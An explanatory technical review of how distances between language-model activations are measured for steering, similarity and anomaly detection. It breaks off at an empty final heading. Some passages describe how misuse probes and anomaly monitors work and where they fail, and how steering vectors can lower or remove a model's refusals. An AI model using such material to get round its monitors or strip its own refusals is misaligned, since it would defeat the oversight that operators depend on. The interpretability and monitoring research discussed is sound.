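# Measuring Distance in a Model's Activations: Metrics for Steering, Similarity and Anomaly Detection

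## Activations, distances and behavioural difference

A neural network handles its input as lists of numbers. In a language model, each layer computes one such list, called an *activation* or hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can measure how far apart two activations are. They need to know how large an edit is when they change activations to alter a model's behaviour, how similar the activations are when they compare two networks, and how unusual an activation is when they monitor a network for problems.

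The difference between two activations is usually measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. This distance doesn't necessarily track what the model does, because activations that are far apart can lead to the same next word and activations that are close together can lead to different ones. Euclidean distance is only one possible *metric*, or rule for measuring lengths in activation space.

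### From activation to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds its own output back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions:

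$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. The equations leave out the normalisation steps of a real model. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

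Let h stand for the activation at some intermediate layer and λ for the activation at the final layer. The remaining layers compute λ from h, so λ = f(h). The model then multiplies λ by an unembedding matrix, which has one row $w_y$ for each token y in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot \lambda)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot \lambda)}$$

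Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and λ is the pair of their logits. Then λ = (0, 0) gives each token 50%, and λ = (2.2, 0) gives 90% and 10%. Only the difference between the logits affects the probabilities, so λ = (12.2, 10) also gives 90% and 10%, although it is about 14 units away from (2.2, 0).

The formula holds only at the last layer, but most interventions take place at earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theorems derived from the formula do not automatically extend to those layers.

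*Steering* means adding a vector v to an activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. One common method, contrastive activation addition, sets v to the average difference between activations on examples that show a behaviour and matched examples that show its opposite. The coefficient α alone does not measure the strength of the intervention, because the typical length of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of αv divided by the average length of the activations at that layer.

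*Probing* reads information from an activation h without changing it. A linear probe uses a list of weights w to compute w·h plus a constant, and researchers often convert the result into the probability that some concept is present. *Monitoring* applies probes to a deployed system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the probe scores hidden states from a middle layer during an ordinary run of the model, and a score above a fixed threshold can trigger a safeguard against misuse in place of the normal reply.

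### Measuring a change in the output

To find out whether a distance between activations means anything, one needs a measure of how much the output changed. The most common is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between two probability distributions p and q:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), the two toy predictions above, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Swapping p and q gives 0.37. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains that the divergence grows very large when q gives a low probability to something likely under p, but much less when q gives a high probability to something unlikely under p. So a study that reports a KL divergence should also report its direction.

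*Hellinger distance* avoids the problem. It is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2:

$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \, \| \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \|$$

For the same pair, the square roots are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.949, 0.316), and the distance is 0.32 in either direction. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome.

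A second push of the same size, from λ = (2.2, 0) to (4.4, 0), raises the toy model's probability of "yes" from 90% to 98.8%. The KL divergence for this push is 0.13, a quarter of its value for the first, and the Hellinger distance is 0.15, down from 0.32. Both are smaller because the probability of "yes" was already high and had less room to rise.

For a step at an intermediate layer there is one more link in the chain, because the later layers may stretch or shrink it before it reaches the output. The *Jacobian* J is the matrix that records this. Its entries are slopes: how much each coordinate of λ changes per unit of change in each coordinate of h. A small step δ in h moves λ by approximately Jδ. Suppose the later layers of the toy model square the first coordinate and leave the second alone, and start from h = (1, 1), where both logits equal 1 and the prediction is 50–50. The Jacobian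 there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 in the first coordinate moves its logit by about 0.2 and raises the probability of "yes" to 55%. The same step in the second coordinate moves its logit by 0.1 and lowers the probability of "yes" to 47.5%. The Jacobian depends on the point at which it is computed. At h = (3, 1), its top-left entry would be 6 instead of 2, and a real transformer has a different Jacobian for every input.

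### Distances, metrics and inner products

A distance, in the strict sense, assigns a number to each pair of points. The number is zero only when the points coincide, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the sum of the two points' distances to any third point. Hellinger distance between distributions meets all three conditions, but KL divergence meets only the first.

A metric, in the geometric sense, assigns a length to each tiny step from each point. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, called the *geodesic*. The Euclidean metric uses the same rule everywhere, so its geodesics are straight lines. If the rule varies from place to place, the shortest path may curve, just as a walker's shortest path may go around a hill instead of over it.

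The rule itself is an *inner product*, a way of multiplying two vectors to get a number. Every inner product on a space of d dimensions has the form $u^\top M v$ for some symmetric matrix M under which every non-zero vector has a positive product with itself. The length of a step u is $\sqrt{u^\top M u}$, and angles come from the same matrix. Setting M to the identity gives ordinary length and ordinary cosine. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use this scheme to put different steering methods on one footing: choose a matrix G(h) at every point h, and the length of a path h(t) that runs from t = 0 to t = 1 is

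$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\left(\frac{dh}{dt}\right)^\top G(h) \, \frac{dh}{dt}} \; dt$$

In the toy model, one could measure each step in h by how far it moves the logits. The matrix is then $J^\top J$, which at h = (1, 1) has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and at h = (3, 1) has 36 and 1. Steps along the first coordinate count for twice their Euclidean length in one place and six times in the other. A metric that measures steps by their effect in a later space is a *pullback metric*. The Fisher metric goes further and measures a step by the KL divergence it causes. (Such output-based rules can give length zero to a step that changes nothing, so strictly speaking they may need a small correction before they count as metrics.)

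### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A probe and a steering vector are both stored as d numbers, but they respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates, so they are different kinds of object. Fitting a probe for truthfulness and then adding its weights to the activation to make the model more truthful treats them as the same kind.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out how steering vectors and probes change when every activation h is rewritten as h' = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A steering vector v is a displacement between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe w must still give the same readings, so w'·h' = w·h for every h, which forces $w' = A^{-\top} w$, the inverse transpose of A applied to w. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a displacement by 100 and divides a slope, a rise per metre,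 by 100.

If A multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, the activation (3, 4) becomes (30, 4). The probe (1, 1) gave a reading of 7 on the original activation. In the new coordinates the probe becomes (0.1, 1), and the reading is still 7. The model and the probe are the same, but adding the probe to the activation as a step is now a different intervention. In the old coordinates the step is (1, 1), which moves both coordinates equally. In the new ones it is (0.1, 1), which is equivalent to a step of (0.01, 1) in the old coordinates and barely changes the first coordinate.

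Mathematicians call an object that transforms like a probe a *covector*. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no non-trivial rule turns covectors into displacements consistently under every invertible A. An inner product M makes the conversion possible by matching w to the displacement $M^{-1}w$. In the example, M = identity in the old coordinates becomes a matrix with 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal in the new ones. The probe then converts to the displacement (10, 1), which is A applied to (1, 1), so the two descriptions agree. Park and colleagues therefore call adding raw probe weights to an activation a "type mismatch", harmless only if the geometry is Euclidean. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to intermediate layers, where a final-layer probe β becomes the covector $J^\top \beta$ and an M is still needed to convert it for steering.

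Yao and colleagues grant that a trained model has one particular set of coordinates, and therefore a definite Euclidean geometry, but they argue that this geometry is a property of one set of weights and not of the function those weights compute. Their argument is strongest inside the attention blocks. In the basic form of attention, one can apply any invertible matrix to the "query" vectors and its inverse transpose to the "key" vectors without changing any output, so lengths and angles among keys are partly accidents of training. The argument is weaker for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. But rotations preserve Euclidean lengths, so the case against Euclidean distance there has to come from measurements of behaviour.

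### Three questions that sound alike

"How different are these activations?" can mean at least three things.

A distance between states compares two activations from the same layer of the same model, often one from before steering and one from after. It should track behavioural difference, meaning that pairs at equal distances should differ about equally in what the model does, and pairs further apart should differ more. The test for steering is stricter. Of all the steps that produce the wanted change, the shortest under the metric should disturb other predictions least.

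To measure how alike two sets of representations are, we compare two tables of activations from two models or two layers, with one row per input text. The tables can have different widths, in which case we can't subtract one from the other. Even when the widths match, rotating every row of a table by 90 degrees moves each point a long way but leaves the arrangement of the points intact. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore begins by deciding which transformations, such as reordering neurons, rotating or rescaling, count as no difference. A similarity index, a single number for how alike the tables are, should ignore those transformations and register all other differences. Klabunde and colleagues note that a high score does not necessarily mean the outputs are similar.

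Anomaly detection measures how far one activation lies from a cloud of reference activations. The cloud is wider in some directions than in others, so a deviation that is routine along one direction can be extraordinary along another. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by adjusting the distance from the mean for the spread in each direction. A useful detector must do more than rank cases well. It must separate the cases of interest from ordinary traffic with a tolerable rate of false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes for harmful requests, which are trained classifiers rather than distances but need to meet the same standard. Probes trained on base models ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well on two successors of each model. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on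 an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful, which is a serious failure for a monitor on live traffic. Anomaly scores have the further limitation that they measure how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. A harmless question in a rare language may land far from the cloud, and a harmful one in everyday English may land inside it.

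### Deciding what counts as behaviour

None of these comparisons with behaviour can begin until someone fixes what behaviour means. There are four common choices.

The full *next-token distribution* takes little compute to obtain and completely describes the model's output at one position, but only at that position. When a model writes a paragraph, each chosen token is fed back in as input, so small differences can build up. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) penalises steering using a proxy for the divergence over a whole generated sequence. To make this tractable, the method approximates the KL divergence at each token and evaluates it along text from the unsteered model rather than text the steered model would produce.

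One can instead keep the *probabilities of a few concept tokens*. Wurgaft and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B which day falls a given number of days after another, and record the probabilities of the seven day names plus a single "other" category. Wang and colleagues use pairs such as "run" and "runs" and track the second form's share of the pair's total probability. They measure *off-target distortion* as the KL divergence over all the remaining tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

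Narrow measures of this kind can miss large changes in behaviour. Suppose a model gives "run" 30%, "runs" 10%, "to" 40% and "the" 20%. A clean intervention would swap the first two figures and change nothing else, raising "runs" from 25% to 75% of the pair's combined probability. A clumsy one might leave "run" at 1%, "runs" at 3%, "to" at 64% and "the" at 32%. "Runs" again has 75% of the pair's probability, and "to" is still twice as likely as "the", so the off-target measure of Wang and colleagues is zero in both cases. But the clumsy intervention has cut the pair's combined probability from 40% to 4%. The KL divergence over the full distribution is 0.22 for the clean change and 0.86 for the clumsy one. Park and colleagues include the pair's combined probability in the off-target distribution, so their measure would distinguish the two interventions.

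A *trait score* is another language model's rating of how strongly the steered answers show a trait such as flattery or refusal. The last measure is *task outcome*, such as the share of maths problems that the model gets right.

These measures often give different results. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviours, choosing the steering strengths by the probability of the matching answer in two-option questions. The average gain on new questions of that kind was 0.124, almost the same as the 0.125 on the questions used to choose the strengths. The results were mixed in free text, which a judge scored from 0 to 4. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, from 2.29 unsteered to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. It could lower refusal but not raise it, and steering in either direction raised hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08.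 Raj did not check the judge against human raters, so the exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. Steering also lowered accuracy on a small sample of grade-school maths problems by 10 points on average, even though Raj had capped the loss on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks at three percentage points when choosing strengths. Only 14 of the 56 individual declines in maths accuracy were statistically clear.

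Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, compared their judges with people and found close agreement. They also saw the same kind of split between multiple-choice and open answers. On two Llama 2 models, a published refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no increase in refusals in open answers. A sycophancy vector did the reverse. Their other experiments suggest one reason for the split. They built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then reassigned the letters. The vectors still pushed the model toward the old letter more than toward the old meaning. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of this effect. On a different dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning.

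Different measures of behaviour sometimes agree. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the same recipe for building steering vectors performed best on most datasets, whether scored by multiple-choice answers or by GPT-4's ratings of free text. A ranking of methods can apparently stay the same across measures even when the size or sign of an individual effect changes.

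As a control, Raj scaled random directions until each disturbed next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real steering vector did, measured by KL divergence. The random directions had almost no effect on the target behaviour, while the real vectors produced an average gain of 0.124. A metric built from that KL divergence would therefore give the random and real vectors roughly the same length.

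## Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Setting the matrix M to the identity at every point gives Euclidean distance. A step of length 1 then has the same length in every direction and from every starting point, whether it flips the model's answer or changes nothing. Cosine similarity uses the same inner product but divides out the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

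Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 1. For vectors u and v of length 1, each measure determines the other, because the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v).

The cosine between two activations also depends on where the origin is. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 0) to both raises the cosine to 0.995, although the distance between them stays the same. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so a shift common to all activations cancels out, and the cosine between two steering vectors doesn't depend on the origin.

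Both measures are useful as defaults because they take almost no computation and need no fitting. A general matrix M for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free entries, which have to be estimated from data or computed from the model, and a bad estimate may be worse than none. Both measures also have a decent record. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, note that cosine agreed well with human judgements of word similarity on older word vectors such as Word2Vec, which give each word one vector regardless of context. The usual steering method, adding a difference of means, works often enough without any special metric. Anyone who proposes a replacement has to show that it predicts or controls behaviour better.

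### The symmetry argument

Yao and colleagues object on principle to some uses of Euclidean quantities. Different weights can compute the same function, so some changes to a model's weights transform its internal activations without changing any output. If such a change alters a quantity computed from those activations, such as the cosine between two of them, that quantity can't be a property of the function. They conclude that a claim about what the model computes can rest only on quantities that no such change affects.

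The inference is close to a definition and hard to dispute, but one can question whether such a change exists where the researcher is measuring, and whether the researcher meant to make a claim about the function at all.

The clearest case is the freedom to change queries and keys together in attention. An attention head multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, $W_Q$, to get a query q, and by another, $W_K$, to get a key k. The dot product q·k determines how much one token attends to another. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix Λ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves every dot product unchanged.

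Among the keys k₁ = (10, 10), k₂ = (10, 1) and k₃ = (0, 10), k₂ is nearer than k₃ to k₁ by both measures, with distances of 9 and 10 and cosines of 0.77 and 0.71. If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, the keys become (1, 10), (1, 1) and (0, 10). The query (1, 2) becomes (10, 2), and its scores with the three keys are still 30, 12 and 20. But k₃ is now much nearer than k₂ to k₁, with a distance of 1 against 9 and a cosine of 0.995 against 0.77.

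Choosing a different fixed M wouldn't help. Doubling every key and halving every query leaves the attention scores unchanged but quadruples the squared length $k^\top M k$ of every key, so the lengths would stay the same only if M = 0. Doubling every key doesn't change the cosines between keys, but stretching some directions more than others can change them.

Many current models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rules out most choices of Λ. Yao and colleagues work out that, when the rotation frequencies all differ, one can still rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. The scale can differ between pairs, so the function still doesn't determine the lengths of keys or the cosines between them.

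The problem has a practical side in KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't question that KeyDiff works, only whether the geometry can explain the computation. They also construct a distance between keys that does survive. If two keys differ by δ, the square of this distance is

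$$\delta^\top \Omega \, \delta, \qquad \text{where } \Omega \text{ is the average of } q q^\top \text{ over the model's queries.}$$

This is the average squared change in attention score from swapping one key for the other. For the single query in the example, k₁ is 18 from k₂ and 10 from k₃ in either set of coordinates. So the symmetry argument applies only to *fixed* metrics at this site, because a metric computed from the model's own queries changes along with the coordinates and gives the same distances.

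### What survives at the residual stream

The same Λ doesn't change the residual stream. It acts on queries and keys after the head has read from the stream, and because the attention scores stay the same, so does the head's output. Distances and cosines within the stream are therefore unchanged, so this transformation gives no reason to reject them.

However, the stream does have the rotational symmetry that Elhage and colleagues describe. Many recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, before each block reads the stream. Rotation is compatible with this step because it doesn't change a vector's root mean square (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, so it treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others, but one can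 rewrite a LayerNorm model to use RMSNorm.

Sweeney (2026) notes in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unless one folds those gains into the neighbouring weights, the only length-preserving changes of coordinates that leave the model's outputs unchanged are reorderings and sign flips. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of seven models in the ways their architectures allow, and no logit moved by more than about 0.00013. Steering vectors relabelled to match kept their effects, although their ten largest coordinates no longer overlapped with the original ten. Lengths and cosines are therefore safer to report than claims about a particular coordinate, which depend on the labelling.

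Absolute length is less reliable. If we double the embeddings and every weight that writes to the stream, every activation in the stream doubles, but normalisation removes the factor before any block reads it. The output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation formula. A distance of twelve units therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, while a distance expressed as a tenth of the typical activation length can reflect the function the model computes.

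Yao and colleagues audit common quantities by the largest family of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. Their main groups are:

| Allowed changes to the activations | Quantities that stay the same | Structure they need |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact rank; span; whether one subspace contains another; canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Linear relations only |
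| Rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Cosine and angle between directions; leading principal components; nearest-neighbour agreement; linear CKA | An inner product, up to scale |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Length and distance; size of a steering intervention; reconstruction error | An inner product with a fixed scale |

CCA and CKA are similarity indices for whole sets of representations. Keys can be stretched by different amounts in different directions, so only the quantities in the top row are safe to use for them. In the residual stream, cosines between directions and ratios of lengths are also safe.

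A single study can switch between using a vector's length and using only its direction without saying so. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, which used one difference-of-means vector in two ways. The vector's length affects the result when it is added to activations, but not when its direction is projected out of them. Both interventions worked, but they don't support quite the same claim about a single refusal direction.

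The symmetry argument shows only that Euclidean distance in the stream doesn't depend on which way the axes point, not that it tracks behaviour. Metrics based on covariance or on outputs don't depend on the axes either, because their matrices rotate along with the stream. For someone working with a single trained model, the argument is mostly a reason to be careful about generalising. Yao and colleagues ask anyone who attributes a geometric finding to more than one set of weights to show first that it is stable across training runs.

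### Do neurons settle the matter?

One reply is that a network's coordinates aren't arbitrary, because some of them mean something. Recent work on neurons, the hidden units inside feed-forward blocks, makes this more plausible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and notes that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

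The number of neurons a model needs per token is less settled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

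Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, they are not the coordinates of the residual stream. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so these vectors can't all be perpendicular, let alone line up with the axes. If the stream rotates, they rotate with it. They give the stream a set of meaningful directions, and in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that these vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. But the directions don't determine how to compare the length of a step along one with the length of a step along another.

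The scale of a neuron's activation is arbitrary even inside the feed-forward block. In the common SwiGLU design, the activation is the product of a gate and a second linear projection of the input. Doubling a neuron's weights in that second projection and halving its output vector doubles its activation but leaves the model's output unchanged. The neuron then contributes four times as much to the squared Euclidean distance between activations.

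The neuron findings support the common practice of taking a direction from one layer and using it at another. Yao and colleagues criticise this practice because layers of equal width don't necessarily share coordinates. But Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is evidence for a shared set of directions, at least in the models they tested.

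### A few enormous coordinates

Training gives a few of the residual stream's coordinates far larger values than the rest, and these coordinates can dominate both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

Timkey and van Schijndel documented this in four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. Cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that both have 180 in that coordinate, and nothing else in common, would have a cosine of about 0.99.

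A coordinate with the same large value in every vector would distort cosine similarity but cancel out of Euclidean distance. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore checked whether the large coordinates also drive the differences between pairs. They deleted the top coordinate and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain. The result was under 3% in the final layer of XLNet, under 5% in the second-to-last layer of BERT, and 99.8% for Word2Vec. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

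They then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence. The coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity.

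The problem persists in some newer models and is much weaker in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the models with very large values, one or two directions account for half to nine-tenths of the variance in the affected layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the extreme values in layer outputs mainly to the first token and to tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, and finds that they fade in the final layers. An average activation that includes the first token may therefore mostly reflect that token.

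Deleting large coordinates as noise would be a mistake, because they can affect the output. At the last layer of many modern models, some coordinates take extreme values for most inputs, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces their function to a tendency to predict frequent words. One can test whether a large coordinate should count so heavily in a distance by changing it and observing how the predictions change.

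### Can vectors that point apart do the same thing?

Steering vectors can have the same effect on behaviour even when their cosine similarity is low or negative. In the two-token model with logits for "yes" and "no", the prediction depends only on the difference between the logits. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, −2) both raise that difference by 1, so they have exactly the same effect on the probabilities, even though their cosine similarity is −0.45.

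In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that the same thing happens in real models. If J is the Jacobian from activations to logits and Jv₀ = 0, then adding v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change the logits to first order, so behaviour alone can't identify v. This is mathematically correct, provided that such a v₀ exists.

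The experiments compared two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One was the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. The other was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores that classifiers gave the steered texts differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

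The −0.54 is weaker evidence than it looks. A principal component has no inherent sign, so the same calculation could just as well have returned the opposite vector and a cosine of +0.54, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the sign. The paper also has no table of trait scores for unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably shifted the traits and plot scores as the strength of the difference-of-means vector rises from 0 to 3, but they don't report the size of the shift for either vector. Two vectors that each barely change sentiment would also produce nearly equal scores.

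A second experiment added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to v, and again found little difference in trait scores. But v was not scaled to length 1, and its length doesn't appear in the paper. The result is hard to interpret without that length, because the addition would turn v by 45 degrees if v had length 1 but by less than 6 degrees if it had length 10. In a further test across different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which isn't small. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for those traits, but their measure already divides by the standard deviation, so extra noise should tend to shrink the measured difference.

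Their appendix has a better-controlled test, in which the added perpendicular vector is as long as v itself. Adding it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had, so the perpendicular direction did affect the output. They stress instead that adding the perpendicular vector caused a smaller change than *replacing* v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a longer step than adding one, by a factor of √2, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if all directions mattered equally. The five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so this geometry may not fully explain them.

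Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space has no effect on outputs has a similar weakness. They based it on directions in which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts, but a model can respond strongly to a push in such a direction. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and lack of effect. The theoretical point that a low cosine doesn't prove two vectors act differently still holds, but the experiments don't establish that nearly opposite vectors have the same effect in a language model.

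### Orthogonal but not independent

People also read meaning into a cosine of zero. If two concept directions are orthogonal, the thought goes, one can change one concept without disturbing the other. That holds at the layer where the two directions sit, but later layers needn't keep them apart. Suppose the next layers act on small steps through the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

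The steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) start out orthogonal and become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied two orthogonal directions that control whether a model refuses a request, one taken from a difference of means and the other found by optimisation. Intervening on either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in the model's activations at later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition than orthogonality, *representational independence*, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged throughout the network. Checking this requires running the model with each direction removed, because the angle between the two vectors isn't enough to establish it.

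Near-orthogonality is also common in high dimensions. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so two unrelated vectors will almost always look nearly orthogonal, even if neither has anything to do with the concept it is meant to represent. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier evidence from near-orthogonal concept vectors, and that rescaling the space to equalise its variance can make random vectors nearly orthogonal too.

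### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Errors of equal Euclidean length can differ in how much they change a model's predictions. An early test used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The reconstruction is never exact. In 2024 Wes Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and compared the result with random replacements at the same Euclidean distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions at least about twice as much, measured by KL divergence.

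Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using random errors drawn to resemble the variation in real activations. Compared with these, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Much of the original gap seems to have come from choosing directions uniformly at random. Errors in those directions are unusually harmless because they mostly point where real activations hardly vary.

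## Distances weighted by covariance

*Mahalanobis distance* measures each step against the usual variation of activations in its direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a reference set of activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The distance between two activations h and h′ is

$$d_\Sigma(h, h') = \sqrt{(h - h')^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h - h')}$$

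This is the general inner product with M = Σ⁻¹. Replacing h′ with the mean μ gives the distance from the centre of the reference set, which can serve as an anomaly score.

*Whitening* subtracts the mean from every activation and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2), which gives uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The Euclidean distance between two whitened activations equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals.

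The distance also has a probabilistic meaning if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density is

$$\ln p(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu) - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det(2\pi\Sigma)$$

The last term is the same for every h, so the squared distance from the mean is −2 ln p(h) plus a constant. Moving from distance 2 to distance 3 lowers the log-density by 2.5 in any direction. The average squared distance from the mean equals the number of dimensions, so even a typical activation in a 4,096-dimensional stream has a distance of around 64.

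Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rewrite every activation as Ah + b, with A invertible, a step δ becomes Aδ and the re-estimated covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The matrices cancel:

$$(A\delta)^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (A\delta) = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

The symmetry argument of Yao and colleagues therefore does not count against this distance, even for attention keys, where Euclidean distance fails. This requires re-estimating Σ, because the old Σ would be a fixed metric like any other. However, the distance depends on the reference data. Two activations can be far apart relative to a sample of legal contracts but close together relative to one of computer code.

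### Unusual steps and consequential steps

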